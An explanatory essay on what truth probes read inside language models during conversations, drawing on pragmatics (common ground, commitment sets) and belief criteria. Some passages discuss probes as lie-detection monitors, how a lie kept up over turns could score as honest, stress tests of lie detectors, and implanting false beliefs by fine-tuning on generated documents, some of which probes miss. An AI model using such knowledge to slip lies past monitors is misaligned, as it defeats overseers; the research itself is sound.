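# Truth, belief and assertion: what truth probes read in a language model during a dialogue

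## What might a truth probe be reading during a conversation?

A truth probe is a small classifier that scores whether a sentence is true, using numbers from inside a language model as the model processes the sentence. The method works because large models tend to represent true and false statements differently. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave LLaMA-2 models simple statements such as "The city of Baghdad is in China" and found directions in the models' internal space that separate true statements from false ones. Researchers often call the probe's score the model's belief.

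That label is harder to justify in a conversation, because speakers joke, play roles, grant points for the sake of argument and take things back. A high probe score during a dialogue could therefore reflect what is true, what the model believes, or what the speakers have asserted and agreed on.

### How a conversation reaches the model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a common word, part of a rarer word, or a punctuation mark. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which revises the list using the tokens that came before. An activation is the list, or vector, that the model computes for one token at one layer. In current models, it has thousands of entries.

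Below the first layer, the vector depends only on the token. *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (2026) illustrates how little a probe can read from that vector. A probe for how prominent each word is in speech reached 62.9% accuracy at that point, close to the baseline, so any accuracy it gained in higher layers came from context.

A model's activations over a sentence depend on the text before it, so the same sentence has different activations in different conversations. Later text doesn't affect them. If a user writes "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and adds two turns later "I was joking", the activations over the first sentence don't change. To see the effect of the retraction, a researcher has to read the activations at a token in or after it.

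Language models, chat-trained or not, "continue a sequence of tokens", according to Hugging Face's software guide *Chat templates*. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a model without chat training, asked for the capital of France, might continue with more questions about capitals, while a model trained on instructions and responses answers "Paris". The chat-trained model still receives the dialogue as a single sequence. Software builds this sequence from a list of messages, each with a role (user, assistant for the model, system for standing instructions). Special tokens, which are reserved entries in the vocabulary, mark where each turn begins and ends. The sequence ends with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) documents that model families use quite different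 markers for the same role.

The model has no separate channel that identifies the speakers, so it can only infer who said what from the turn markers and the words. Anyone can also give the model a transcript containing assistant turns that it never produced. Researchers often use such replayed conversations in experiments because they can fix every word of the dialogue in advance.

### What the probe computes

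A linear probe reduces an activation to one number:

s = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation at a chosen token and layer. The vector w has one weight for each entry of h, and w·h is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The bias b is a number that shifts the threshold. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, with 0.5 at z = 0. Training on labelled statements sets w and b, and the direction of w is the probe's truth direction.

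A two-dimensional example with invented numbers shows how a probe works. Let w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5, and suppose the model processes two sentences with no text before them.

- "Canberra is the capital of Australia" gives h = (1.5, 0.5). Then w·h = 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, adding b gives 2.0, and s = 0.88.
- "Sydney is the capital of Australia" gives h = (0.2, 1.4). Then w·h = 0.4 − 1.4 = −1.0, adding b gives −1.5, and s = 0.18.

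Now suppose the Sydney sentence follows a conversation in which a user has insisted that it is true, and the activation moves to (1.0, 0.6). The score becomes σ(0.9) = 0.71. This shows that the activation moved along w, but not why. If the activation had instead moved to (1.2, 3.4), which is further away, the score would have stayed at 0.18, because that move is at right angles to w. A model can therefore represent a lot about a conversation without changing this probe's score.

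The choice of token and layer matters as much as the formula. Marks and Tegmark read the activation over the punctuation mark that ends the statement, at layer 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model, and centred their data so they needed no b. *LUMOS* (2026) describes using a separate probe for each layer at the last token of a question and answer, then selecting the best layer. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, averaged the last layer over all the tokens of an answer. Each readout is therefore specific to its tokens and layer, and readouts from different places may not measure the same thing.

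Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* that chat formatting shifts a probe's scores up or down as a whole, so they compared scores between kinds of statement instead of relying on raw values. A score of 0.71 in a dialogue means little without knowing how a true statement such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia" scores in the same place.

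### One false sentence in three dialogues

"Sydney is the capital of Australia" is a convenient test sentence because the facts are simple and the mistake is common. Suppose the model under study answers "Canberra" when asked for the capital with no earlier conversation and no reason to pretend. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) used this kind of questioning to identify a model's "default belief". They sampled five answers to each question from the plain helpful assistant, with some randomness, and took a consistent answer as the belief.

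The false sentence can then enter a conversation in several ways. The user may assert it by saying, "I grew up there, Sydney is the capital." The model may say it in a game, such as a quiz in which every answer has to be wrong. Or the two may suppose it for the sake of argument and discuss where the embassies would be if Sydney were the capital. The commitments that the user and the model make differ across these cases, even though the wording hardly changes.

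| Dialogue | User has vouched for | Model has vouched for | Both accept for now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model asked cold | nothing | Canberra | Canberra, if the user takes the answer |
| User asserts Sydney, model yet to reply | Sydney | nothing | nothing yet |
| Model says Sydney in a game | nothing | Sydney, as a move in the game | Sydney, inside the game |
| Both suppose Sydney | nothing | nothing | Sydney, until the argument ends |

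Some cells are open to dispute because theories of conversation differ on whether a move in a game commits a player to anything and whether silence counts as agreement.

### Three readings of a high score

**World truth.** On the first reading, the score follows whether the proposition is true, regardless of what anyone thinks or says. It should then stay low for Sydney in every row of the table. World truth can affect the score only through what the model has learned, so this reading can hold only where the model is right. Marks and Tegmark limited "truth" to the factuality of simple, uncontroversial statements and acknowledged that such statements cannot separate what is true from what people commonly believe.

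**Model belief.** On the second reading, the score follows a state of the model that represents the proposition as true and guides the model's inferences and choices across settings. What should count as such a state is debated. This reading also predicts a low score for the Sydney sentence, unless the user has actually persuaded the model. In that case, the model's other answers should change along with the score. For example, it should start sending a traveller who wants to see the federal parliament to Sydney. Because the model knows the right answer at the outset, the Sydney sentence cannot distinguish world truth from model belief. Distinguishing them would require a proposition the model is mistaken about.

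A change in a probe's readout is weak evidence that the model changed its mind. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) makes this point about a guessing game in which a model holds a secret and researchers repeatedly probe for it. The readout drifted over the game, and the researchers interpreted the drift as a changing belief. The drift is equally consistent with new input putting the model in a new state, with no earlier belief to revise.

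**Conversational record.** On the third reading, the score tracks what the speakers have put on record, which may be neither true nor believed. Probing of this kind predates the current work on truth directions. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) describes probes for propositions whose truth depends only on the text, such as whether a chest in a short text is empty or contains a key.

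A probe's score could follow one part of the record without following the others. A speaker's commitments are the propositions they have publicly vouched for and can be held to until they retract them. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) represents these as a list for each speaker, which grows with claims and concessions and shrinks with retractions. The common ground is what all participants accept for the purposes of the conversation and take each other to accept. *Distributed Partial Information Puzzles* (2026) uses a simple version for groups building a block structure together, in which a relation between blocks enters the common ground of two or more people once they accept it at the same time. A score that tracks the user's commitments would rise as soon as the user makes the claim about Sydney. A score that tracks the model's commitments would rise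 only when the model repeats the claim, and a score that tracks the common ground would rise even if the two merely suppose it.

People's beliefs often differ from the shared record of a conversation, and researchers now test for the same difference in models. *Believed but Not Said* (2026) reports on group discussions between model agents in which each agent answers privately, outside the chat. In one version of the private question, the agent has to give the answer it believes, and in another, the answer the group settled on.

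The test sentence is itself an utterance and has to appear in someone's turn, which complicates measurement. Sturgeon and colleagues put it in the user's turn, and von Klinski and colleagues put it in the assistant's. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, added a yes/no question as a user message and then scored both "Yes" and "No" as the model's reply. If the probe tracks commitments, placing the sentence in a speaker's turn could create the commitment that the researcher hopes to detect. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that asking the question may itself shift the representations. Sturgeon and colleagues rescored their statements in the assistant's turn and found no significant change in their results, which is some reassurance for their setup.

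### The rival: the score follows the expected answer

The probe's score may instead reflect only how well a reply fits the text so far, since language models are trained to predict text. In a quiz where every answer must be wrong, "Sydney" fits. The score could rise for that reason alone, even if the model has no belief about the answer and doesn't track who has vouched for what.

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer model on data in which true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false statements alongside other false ones. The model first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true statements from false ones linearly, which improved its predictions of what came next. If large models acquire truth directions in the same way, a run of false statements in a dialogue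 would probably disturb those directions.

A truth probe might be reading how well an answer fits the context rather than whether it is true, and the evidence for this varies by probe. An answer can fit because it is probable or because it follows the instructions, and von Klinski and colleagues tested both. In the first test, a scoring rule and several worked examples rewarded wrong answers, which made the wrong answer the likelier continuation. They report the AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true answer above a false one, where 0.5 is guessing. On Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on plain statements about cities and Spanish words scored 0.98, so it was not following likelihood. A probe built from instructions to be honest or dishonest scored 0.40. In the second test, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer obeyed it. The plain-statement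 probe scored 0.07, almost always ranking the wrong answer above the correct one, so a probe that doesn't follow likelihood may still favor answers that follow instructions.

The expected answer and the record often agree, which makes them hard to tell apart, but they can differ. If a user asserts that Sydney is the capital of Australia and asks a well-trained assistant to confirm it, the record contains the user's commitment to Sydney, while the expected answer is a polite correction to Canberra.

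### Why the difference matters for monitoring

Researchers first used probes for diagnosis and have since turned them into active safety monitors, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) recounts. A monitor can score every token as the model generates it and flag a conversation in the middle of an answer. This takes little extra compute because the monitor reuses computation the model has already done. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes one such monitor for hacking requests. Suppose an operator sets an alarm for lies to go off when the model asserts something with a low truth score. If the score follows model belief, the alarm catches a model that tells a customer Australia's capital is Sydney while believing it is Canberra. It also goes off falsely during the quiz, and too many false alarms make a service unusable. If the score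 follows the model's own commitments, asserting the falsehood raises the score, and a lie kept up over several turns comes to look like an honest statement. If it follows the common ground, the score rises when the customer believes the lie, which makes the alarm less likely to go off. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) has evaluators write down which claim a monitor's score is meant to support before they compare thresholds. Lampinen and colleagues give operators a concrete reason to do this. In conversations that they replayed to Google's Gemma 3 model, the readout reversed for questions on the topic under discussion but stayed roughly the same for general science questions. An operator who checked the probe only on general facts would have missed the reversal.

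## How do linguists represent what has been said and agreed?

Philosophers and linguists have modeled the common ground and each speaker's commitments separately. Recent models combine the two, and a short exchange about Sydney shows why.

### The context set

In his 1978 paper "Assertion", the philosopher Robert Stalnaker treated conversation as a way of narrowing down possibilities. A possible world is a complete way things could be, and a proposition is the set of worlds in which it is true. The context set, c, contains every world that fits what the participants take for granted. When a speaker asserts p and nobody objects, the participants drop the worlds in which p is false:

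c′ = c ∩ p

Suppose two people haven't settled which city is Australia's capital or where the embassies are, and only two cities are in play. Their context set has four worlds:

- w1: Canberra is the capital and the embassies are in Canberra.
- w2: Canberra is the capital and the embassies are in Sydney.
- w3: Sydney is the capital and the embassies are in Sydney.
- w4: Sydney is the capital and the embassies are in Canberra.

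"Sydney is the capital" is the set {w3, w4}, so if nobody objects, the assertion rules out w1 and w2. If someone then adds that the embassies are in the capital, which is the set {w1, w3}, only w3 remains. Both people now take for granted that the embassies are in Sydney, although neither said so.

Intersection can only remove worlds, so it models a change of mind poorly. If the two people had first agreed on Canberra, their context set would be {w1, w2}, and adding the Sydney claim would leave it empty. They would have to restore worlds they had already removed, which intersection can't do. Retraction has the same problem, because the set {w3, w4} doesn't record whose claim removed the other two worlds.

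A set of worlds also doesn't specify whose information it represents. Bart Geurts gives an example in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy survey, *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024). Betty tells two men that she will be in town tomorrow. If she emails them separately, both have the information, but neither knows that the other has it. If she emails them jointly, the information is common ground between them, yet the same set of worlds represents it in both cases.

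### Accepting something without believing it

Stalnaker (2002), in *Common Ground*, explained what makes information common to a group, starting from common belief. A proposition is common belief when everyone in the group believes it, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on without end. In the simplest conversations, the common ground is just what the group commonly believes.

People also take for granted things they don't believe, so Stalnaker replaced belief with acceptance in the first step of the definition of common ground. Accepting a proposition means treating it as true for some reason and temporarily ignoring the possibility that it is false. In his definition, a proposition is common ground when everyone accepts it for the purposes of the conversation, everyone believes that everyone accepts it, everyone believes that everyone believes this, and so on.

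Acceptance is weaker than belief. To accept something is to treat it as true, and believing it is only the simplest reason to do so. A court presumes that a defendant is innocent in order to be fair, and a planner assumes that a flood will come to prepare for one. Neither has to believe the assumption, and both can drop it once it has served its purpose.

In one of Stalnaker's examples, Alice tells Bob at a cocktail party that "the man drinking a martini" is a philosopher. Bob knows that the glass contains Perrier, but he doesn't correct her because the drink doesn't matter. It is now common ground that the man is drinking a martini, though Bob doesn't believe it. Alice and Bob could even keep using the description when both know about the Perrier and each knows that the other knows, because it picks out the right man. Common ground can therefore include a proposition that nobody in the conversation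 believes.

Only the first step of the definition allows this kind of pretence. The participants must actually believe that they all accept the same things, or they will misunderstand each other. Stalnaker points out that this applies even to a liar, who can deceive a listener only if the listener has the information needed to interpret the lie.

A proposition can also become common ground without anyone asserting it. In another of his examples, Alice says she can't come to a meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport. Bob didn't know she had a sister, but he has no reason to doubt it, so he adds it to the common ground. Philosophers call this accommodation. A user could introduce the Sydney mistake the same way by writing, "I'm visiting the Australian capital and need a hotel near the Opera House." If the model recommends a hotel without comment, it has let the mistake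 pass, much as Bob did with the martini.

### Commitment stores and scorekeeping

Common ground doesn't record who said what. The logician Charles Hamblin had already proposed a way to do that in his 1970 book *Fallacies*. He gave each participant in a dialogue a running list of commitments, called a commitment store. Participants can remove a statement from their own store by saying "no commitment" to it. Douglas Walton stresses that we infer commitments in Hamblin's sense from what people say and how they act, and that they are not states of mind. Someone with only a transcript could therefore fill in the stores.

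Removing a statement is harder than adding one. Suppose a user has said that Sydney is the capital and that parliament sits in the capital, which together imply that parliament sits in Sydney. If she then denies any commitment to that conclusion, she has to give up at least one of the two claims, and the commitment store alone doesn't determine which. Retraction can also leave an opponent with no commitments to argue from, as in one of Hamblin's systems, where both participants can keep retracting forever.

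David Lewis broadened the idea in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979). The score in a baseball game consists of seven numbers, including each team's runs and the current count of balls, strikes and outs. Lewis proposed that a conversation also has a score, and that one component of it is what the participants presuppose. As Sider explains in *Lewis on Scorekeeping*, the score affects which sentences are true or acceptable at that point, much as it affects which plays are correct in baseball. Unlike a batter, who can't undo a third strike by carrying on as if he had only two, a speaker can often make something agreed by talking as if it already were. This is called accommodation.

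Robert Brandom built a general theory of language on scorekeeping in *Making It Explicit* (1994). In his version, each participant keeps their own score of what everyone, including themselves, is committed to and entitled to claim, and no one's score is official. A speaker who asserts something takes on a responsibility to justify it if challenged. In the first section's example, the user who claimed that Sydney is the capital added, "I grew up there." On Brandom's account, that remark offers grounds for the claim, but a listener may decide the grounds are poor and treat the user as committed to the claim without being entitled to it.

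### A commitment set for each speaker

In 2001, the linguist Christine Gunlogson proposed that the main effect of a declarative sentence with falling intonation is to add its content to the speaker's own public commitments. Farkas and Bruce (2009) argue in *On Reacting to Assertions and Polar Questions* that this account is incomplete, because a speaker who asserts something is usually also trying to get the others to agree. They combine Gunlogson's individual commitments with Stalnaker's common ground.

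In their model, each speaker has a commitment set, which contains what that speaker has publicly committed to in the conversation and the others have not yet agreed to. What everyone has agreed to goes into the common ground, together with shared background knowledge. Open issues sit on the Table, a stack with the latest issue on top. The participants try to clear the Table, ideally by adding to the common ground.

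When a speaker asserts p, three changes follow:

1. p enters the speaker's commitment set.
2. The sentence and its content go on top of the Table.
3. The conversation now points towards a future common ground that includes p.

The common ground doesn't change yet, so the other person can still object. If they agree, p enters their set too. Because p is now in every participant's set, it moves from those sets and the Table into the common ground.

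A yes/no question such as "Is Sydney the capital?" puts an issue on the Table but, unlike an assertion, doesn't commit the person who asks it to an answer. If the model answers "yes", the claim that Sydney is the capital enters only the model's set of commitments, and it becomes common ground once the user accepts the answer. Listeners can confirm an assertion by not objecting, although Farkas and Bruce regard this as the weakest form of confirmation. Silence after a question normally leaves the issue unresolved.

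### The Sydney example, move by move

The table below applies this model to a user and a language model. "Sydney" stands for the proposition that Sydney is the capital, and "background" stands for whatever the two shared at the start, which we assume doesn't settle whether it is.

| Move | User's set | Model's set | Table | Common ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | empty | empty | empty | background |
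| User asserts: "Sydney is the capital" | Sydney | empty | Sydney | background |
| Model accepts: "Yes, it is" | empty | empty | empty | background + Sydney |
| Model disputes it instead: "No, it isn't" | Sydney | not Sydney | Sydney, not Sydney | background |
| After the dispute, they agree to disagree | Sydney | not Sydney | empty | background |
| After the dispute, user retracts: "I take that back" | empty | not Sydney | not Sydney | background |
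| After acceptance, user retracts: "I was joking" | empty | Sydney | Sydney | background |
| From the start, both suppose Sydney | empty | empty | empty | background + Sydney, for now |
| They end the supposition | empty | empty | empty | background |

Although the speakers' own sets are empty in the acceptance row, the user and the model are both still committed to the claim about Sydney, because a speaker's total commitments are the speaker's own set plus the common ground. Acceptance moves the claim from a speaker's own set to the common ground, which contains the commitments they share.

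The dispute puts the conversation into what Farkas and Bruce call a crisis, since no consistent common ground could include both claims on the Table. Agreeing to disagree ends the crisis without changing either person's commitments, but it limits what they can say next. Farkas and Bruce note that if two people have agreed to disagree about whether Sam is home, it would be odd for one of them to say, "Since Sam is home, the children are not alone." Similarly, the user can keep insisting that Sydney is the capital but can't expect the model to accept that as a starting point.

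Farkas and Bruce leave retraction aside as too complex for their paper. The two retraction rows extend their framework by assuming that retracting a claim removes it from the speaker's total commitments and leaves the other person's unchanged. After a dispute, retraction only empties the user's set. The model's denial stays on the Table until the user accepts it, because someone who takes back a claim hasn't yet agreed to its opposite.

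If the user retracts the claim about Sydney after the model has accepted it, the claim leaves the common ground because the user no longer stands behind it. But the model said "Yes, it is" and hasn't taken that back, so the claim returns to the model's own set of commitments, even though it began as the user's joke. Many listeners would say that the model's agreement should lapse too if it rested only on the user's word. To produce that result, the record has to include the source of each commitment. Gunlogson argued in 2008 for recording these sources, and Farkas and Bruce say their framework could include them.

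Taking a claim back doesn't erase the fact that the speaker made it. In the model described in *Assertions and Questions*, rejecting the last move restores the earlier state of the commitments, but the full sequence of states stays on record. After the user says "I was joking", both speakers can still talk about the joke. Similarly, Stalnaker points out that everyone present normally notices an utterance, so it becomes common ground that the speaker made the claim even if the listener rejects it. The table leaves out these facts about who said what.

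The supposition rows rely on Stalnaker's idea of acceptance, because neither person vouches for what is supposed. When the supposition ends, Sydney leaves the common ground and neither person has anything to take back. If the two have already agreed on Canberra, adding Sydney would make the common ground inconsistent, so they need a temporary copy with Canberra taken out. They return to the original when they finish.

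### Is common ground made of attitudes or commitments?

Stalnaker defines common ground by what people accept and believe. Geurts proposed in 2019 that it consists of commitments between people. He writes C_xy(p) for "x is committed to y to act in a way consistent with p". The commitment entitles y to rely on p and to hold x responsible if p is false. A person can have such a commitment without realising it, just as someone who signs a contract can be bound by a clause they never read.

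Two people share a commitment to p when each is committed to the other: C_xy(p) and C_yx(p). Geurts distinguishes this from merely acknowledging the other person's commitment. A model that replies, "I understand that's your view, but it's Canberra," acknowledges that the user is committed to Sydney without sharing the commitment. (Geurts calls this "acceptance", but he doesn't mean what Stalnaker means by the word.) He argues that x can't be committed to y unless y acknowledges it:

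If C_xy(p), then C_yx(C_xy(p)).

The principle can be applied to its own result without limit, and each application adds another level of commitment. Two people who share a commitment are therefore committed at every level, and on this view their shared commitment is the common ground.

Geurts's main argument against Stalnaker is about these layers. Taken literally, Stalnaker's definition requires infinitely many levels of beliefs about other people's beliefs, and hardly anyone can follow more than the first few. Commitments avoid the problem because people can have them without mentally representing them. Stalnaker presents his account as an idealisation, and its defenders can also limit the number of levels, as the philosophers Kent Bach and Robert Harnish did by stopping at three. Geurts grants in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that a limited version is coherent and has some empirical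 support. His argument therefore counts against the unlimited definition, but not against the broader idea that common ground consists of attitudes.

Evidence from child development bears on the limited version too. Rakoczy and Behne (2019), in *Commitment sharing as crucial step toward a developmentally plausible speech act theory?*, write that young children communicate before they seem able to form beliefs about other people's beliefs, which is a puzzle for theories that explain communication through such beliefs. Harris (2019), in *Intention and commitment in speech acts*, defends an account based on speakers' intentions. He agrees that children under four consistently fail the standard verbal tests of whether they understand what others think. But newer non-verbal tests have found signs of this ability in toddlers and even infants. The verbal tests may be too demanding for young children,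 though Harris acknowledges that researchers haven't settled the question.

Harris's best argument against commitments is a case of shared error. Suppose the user says that Canberra is the capital and the model agrees, but later both come to believe they agreed on Sydney. On Geurts's view, the commitment to Canberra could remain in force and still be common ground. Yet it would not affect what either of them does, because both would plan around Sydney. Harris concludes that people have good reason to care more about what their listeners believe than about commitments.

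A defender of commitments can reply that the original agreement still matters, because if the two saw a transcript, they would realize that they had made a mistake and had to correct it. The agreement explains why they ought to return to Canberra, but not why they acted on Sydney in the meantime. Beliefs about the record seem better for predicting what people will do, while commitments seem better for deciding what others can hold them to.

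In *Intention and commitment in speech acts*, Harris also sketches a way to explain commitments without treating them as basic. People who exchange information usually share the aim that at least one of them learns something and nobody ends up misinformed. Asserting something you don't believe conflicts with that aim, so others can fairly criticise you for it. A con artist may never have shared the aim, but Harris replies that it is normally wrong to make someone think you share it.

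The two views describe some conversations differently. In one of Geurts's examples, a driver stopped for speeding asks a police officer, "Is there any way we can settle this right now?" Both know that he is offering a bribe, and each knows that the other knows, but he hasn't said so and could deny it. On Geurts's account, they share a belief but not a commitment. Stalnaker also wanted to keep the bribe out of the common ground, because one of the parties isn't prepared to acknowledge it. Geurts objects that this contradicts Stalnaker's own account, in which shared belief implies acceptance. Stalnaker could avoid the contradiction by allowing people to believe something without accepting it for the purposes of the conversation, but then acceptance would no longer be simply a weaker form of belief.

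The views can also diverge when someone gives in just to end an argument. Suppose the user says, "Fine, it's Canberra," and then asks for a hotel in Sydney within walking distance of the federal parliament. The user is committed to Canberra and the model can hold them to it, so on Geurts's view Canberra is common ground. On Stalnaker's view it isn't, because the user isn't treating it as true even within the conversation. The opposite happens in another of Stalnaker's cases, where two people are sitting in a room and the power fails. The outage becomes common ground at once through their shared awareness, although nobody has vouched for anything. Geurts can account for this case only by adding that shared belief normally brings shared commitment.

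A misunderstood joke is harder for both accounts. If the user is joking about Sydney and the model takes the claim seriously, Stalnaker can say that they have different beliefs about the common ground, which he calls a defective context. That describes the confusion well, but it doesn't determine whether the model may hold the user to the claim. Geurts's principle doesn't determine this either, because it makes acknowledgement necessary for a commitment but not sufficient.

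The dispute matters for language models because they receive a transcript as input. According to *Contextology*, a central principle of Stalnaker's picture is that the state of a conversation depends on the participants' private states of information. Those states can change while nobody is speaking, and the transcript may not show it. A model could track commitments largely from who said what, but to track common ground in Stalnaker's sense, it would have to infer what the user silently accepts. In a replayed conversation, the assistant turns would also add claims the model never produced to its commitment set.

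*Scorekeeping* (2018) treats adding to the common ground and taking on a commitment as complementary descriptions of assertion, and Geurts expects a full theory of communication to need both attitudes and commitments. For an experiment on a language model, it makes sense to define common ground and commitment separately and leave open which one a probe tracks.

### Assertion, lie, supposition and quotation

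With the record and the speaker's belief kept apart, it is possible to define several kinds of speech precisely.

| Act | Change to the record | Speaker's own belief |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere assertion of p | p enters the speaker's set and goes on the Table | believes p |
| Lie that p | the same as for a sincere assertion | believes p is false |
| Supposition that p | p enters the common ground temporarily, once the others go along | may or may not believe p |
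| Quotation of someone who said p | "that person said p" enters the speaker's set, and p itself enters no set | may or may not believe p |
| Retraction of p | p leaves the speaker's total commitments | may or may not still believe p |

A lie and a sincere assertion change the record in the same way. eCampusOntario's *Pragmatics*, an introductory textbook, treats an assertion as making public that the speaker believes something. A liar makes public a belief they don't have. This account also explains Moore's paradox, the puzzle of why it sounds odd to say, "Sydney is the capital, but I don't believe it." The speaker makes a belief public and then denies having it.

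Under this definition, whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes, not on whether it is true. A user who says that Sydney is the capital and believes it is mistaken but isn't lying. Someone who wrongly believes that Sydney is the capital and says "Canberra" to mislead a tourist is lying, even though the statement is true. Many philosophers add that a liar must intend to deceive. The definition in the table leaves out intention because it would be one more thing to establish about a language model.

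The wrong-answers quiz from the first section falls between assertion and supposition. When the model says "Sydney", its answer has the form of an assertion, but the user who set the rules has no reason to hold the model to it afterwards. On Geurts's principle, the model therefore makes no commitment to the user that Sydney is the capital. Both of them treat "Sydney" only as an answer within the game. The model isn't lying either, because the user asked for false answers.

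A speaker can quote a claim without committing to it, though the context may suggest that they believe it. A user who writes "My uncle says Sydney is the capital" commits to the uncle having said so, but not to Sydney being the capital. The model can reply "I'm sure he does," which accepts the report but not the uncle's claim. If the model had just asked which city is the capital, however, the same sentence would suggest that the user believes the uncle, and the model could reasonably ask whether the user agrees with him.

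## What would count as a belief of the model's own?

Whether a speaker is lying depends on what the speaker believes, so we can say a language model is lying only if there is some way to identify its beliefs. The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for calling something inside a model a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree. They look inside the model because the usual ways to find out what people believe, such as offering them bets, don't work on a language model, which can't receive the winnings.

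### Would a record of the conversation pass?

**Accuracy** means that the decoded beliefs are mostly true on questions where the model should know the answer. Researchers test this by scoring settled facts, such as the capitals of countries, with no earlier conversation. The test presents "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Sydney is the capital of Australia" in the same way, so a probe that tracked only what speakers had asserted would score them alike and fail. A probe that tracked the common ground could pass, because common ground includes background knowledge that most people share. It would differ from a probe of the model's own beliefs only after the user and the model had agreed on Sydney. Like Marks and Tegmark, Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that tests on uncontroversial facts can't separate truth from common belief.

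**Coherence** means the scores fit together logically. If "Paris is in France" gets a high score, "Paris is not in France" should get a low one, and rewording a sentence shouldn't change its score. The same probe should work on combinations, such as two facts joined by "and". Researchers can test coherence without knowing the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a model's degrees of belief in the two should add up to 1.

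The question of whether the number of stars is even or odd could help separate belief from commitment. If nobody in a dialogue has mentioned the stars, nobody is committed to either answer. A probe for commitments might then score "even" and "odd" at 0.05 each, while a probe for degrees of belief might score them at 0.5 each. A user can also be committed to two claims without being committed to what they jointly imply. Stalnaker's context set automatically includes such consequences, so a probe for common ground would do better on this part of the test than a probe for commitments.

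**Uniformity** means that one way of decoding works across subjects. A probe trained on cities should also work on plants or numbers, and a direction that flips between subjects fails the criterion. Herrmann and Levinstein include it partly because researchers want to read beliefs on subjects where they don't know the answers. They saw some evidence against uniformity in Marks and Tegmark's results, where plain and negated statements about cities separated along different directions. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) offers preliminary evidence that consistent truth directions appear in capable models but not in weaker ones. A record of claims could easily meet this criterion, because people can make claims about anything.

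**Use** means that the model relies on the representation, as one relies on a belief, to decide what to write. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's illustrations, a model must choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple for a walk in the rain. Researchers push its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model then recommends the newspaper, it was using that representation. A record also guides what a speaker says, so this criterion separates beliefs from records only if researchers check which outputs change. If they edit the activation for "Sydney is the capital" and the model starts sending travellers who want to see parliament to a different city, the edited state works like a belief. If only the model's summary of what the user claimed changes, the state works like a record.

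### The criteria in practice

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four criteria to language models. They trained linear probes on the residual stream, the running vector that each layer adds to, and on single attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behavior, which supports use. Probes trained on varied data found truth directions that held across topics. Coherence was only moderate. Probes on single attention heads gave the most encouraging results, and Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have beliefs on accounts that define belief by its role.

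In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) doubt that passing these tests is enough, because a model might accept propositions without believing them. Accepted propositions also affect what a model predicts, occur across subjects and have to be fairly consistent, so acceptance could meet all four criteria. To tell the two apart, they would vary the context, the evidence and the practical stakes, because beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptance changes with what is at stake.

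Suppose a user and a model are imagining that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the user then asks where to send a real passport application to the federal government. If the model had only accepted the claim that Sydney is the capital, it should now stop relying on it, but if it believed the claim, it should keep relying on it until someone produced contrary evidence, such as an official map.

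Even this test has a complication, because a belief could also vary between contexts if, as some philosophers argue, beliefs come in fragments that are active in some contexts and not in others. Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria apply to a model at a single moment and don't specify how its beliefs should change during a conversation.

### Beliefs that nobody stated in the conversation

A cleaner way to separate belief from the record is to give a model a false belief that nobody has mentioned in the conversation. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this by fine-tuning, or further training an existing model on new text. For each false claim, they generated 40,000 documents that treated it as true, such as news articles and textbook passages, and mixed them with an equal number of ordinary web pages. In one case, the documents gave the standard temperature for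 baking a cake as 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. Most of the experiments used Llama 3.3 70B, with 24 false claims.

They measured the depth of a belief in three ways:

- **Generality.** The model had to do tasks that depended on the claim without mentioning it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.
- **Robustness.** The researchers told the model that it had been trained on something false, had it look for errors in a text that contained the claim, or set another model to argue against it over four turns.
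- **Internal representation.** They checked whether probes scored the claim like something the model had learned normally.

A comparison condition put the claims in a system prompt, using the most convincing of 20 versions. Prompted and fine-tuned models both used most of the claims in their work. When challenged, the prompted models often gave them up, while the fine-tuned models mostly kept them. Longer reasoning made almost no difference in a test on Qwen3-32B. In one case, the fine-tuned model acknowledged that 350°F was common advice and still chose 450°F.

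How well a claim could be implanted depended on how plausible it was. For the stricter test in the last column of the table, the researchers looked for any direction that separated the implanted falsehoods from true statements. They used the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and always tested the probe on a subject it hadn't been trained on.

| False claim | Example | When challenged | Strict probe |
|---|---|---|---|
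| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | mostly kept | missed all |
| Plausible earlier event | Golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | mostly kept | missed 3 of 5 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | mostly kept | detected |
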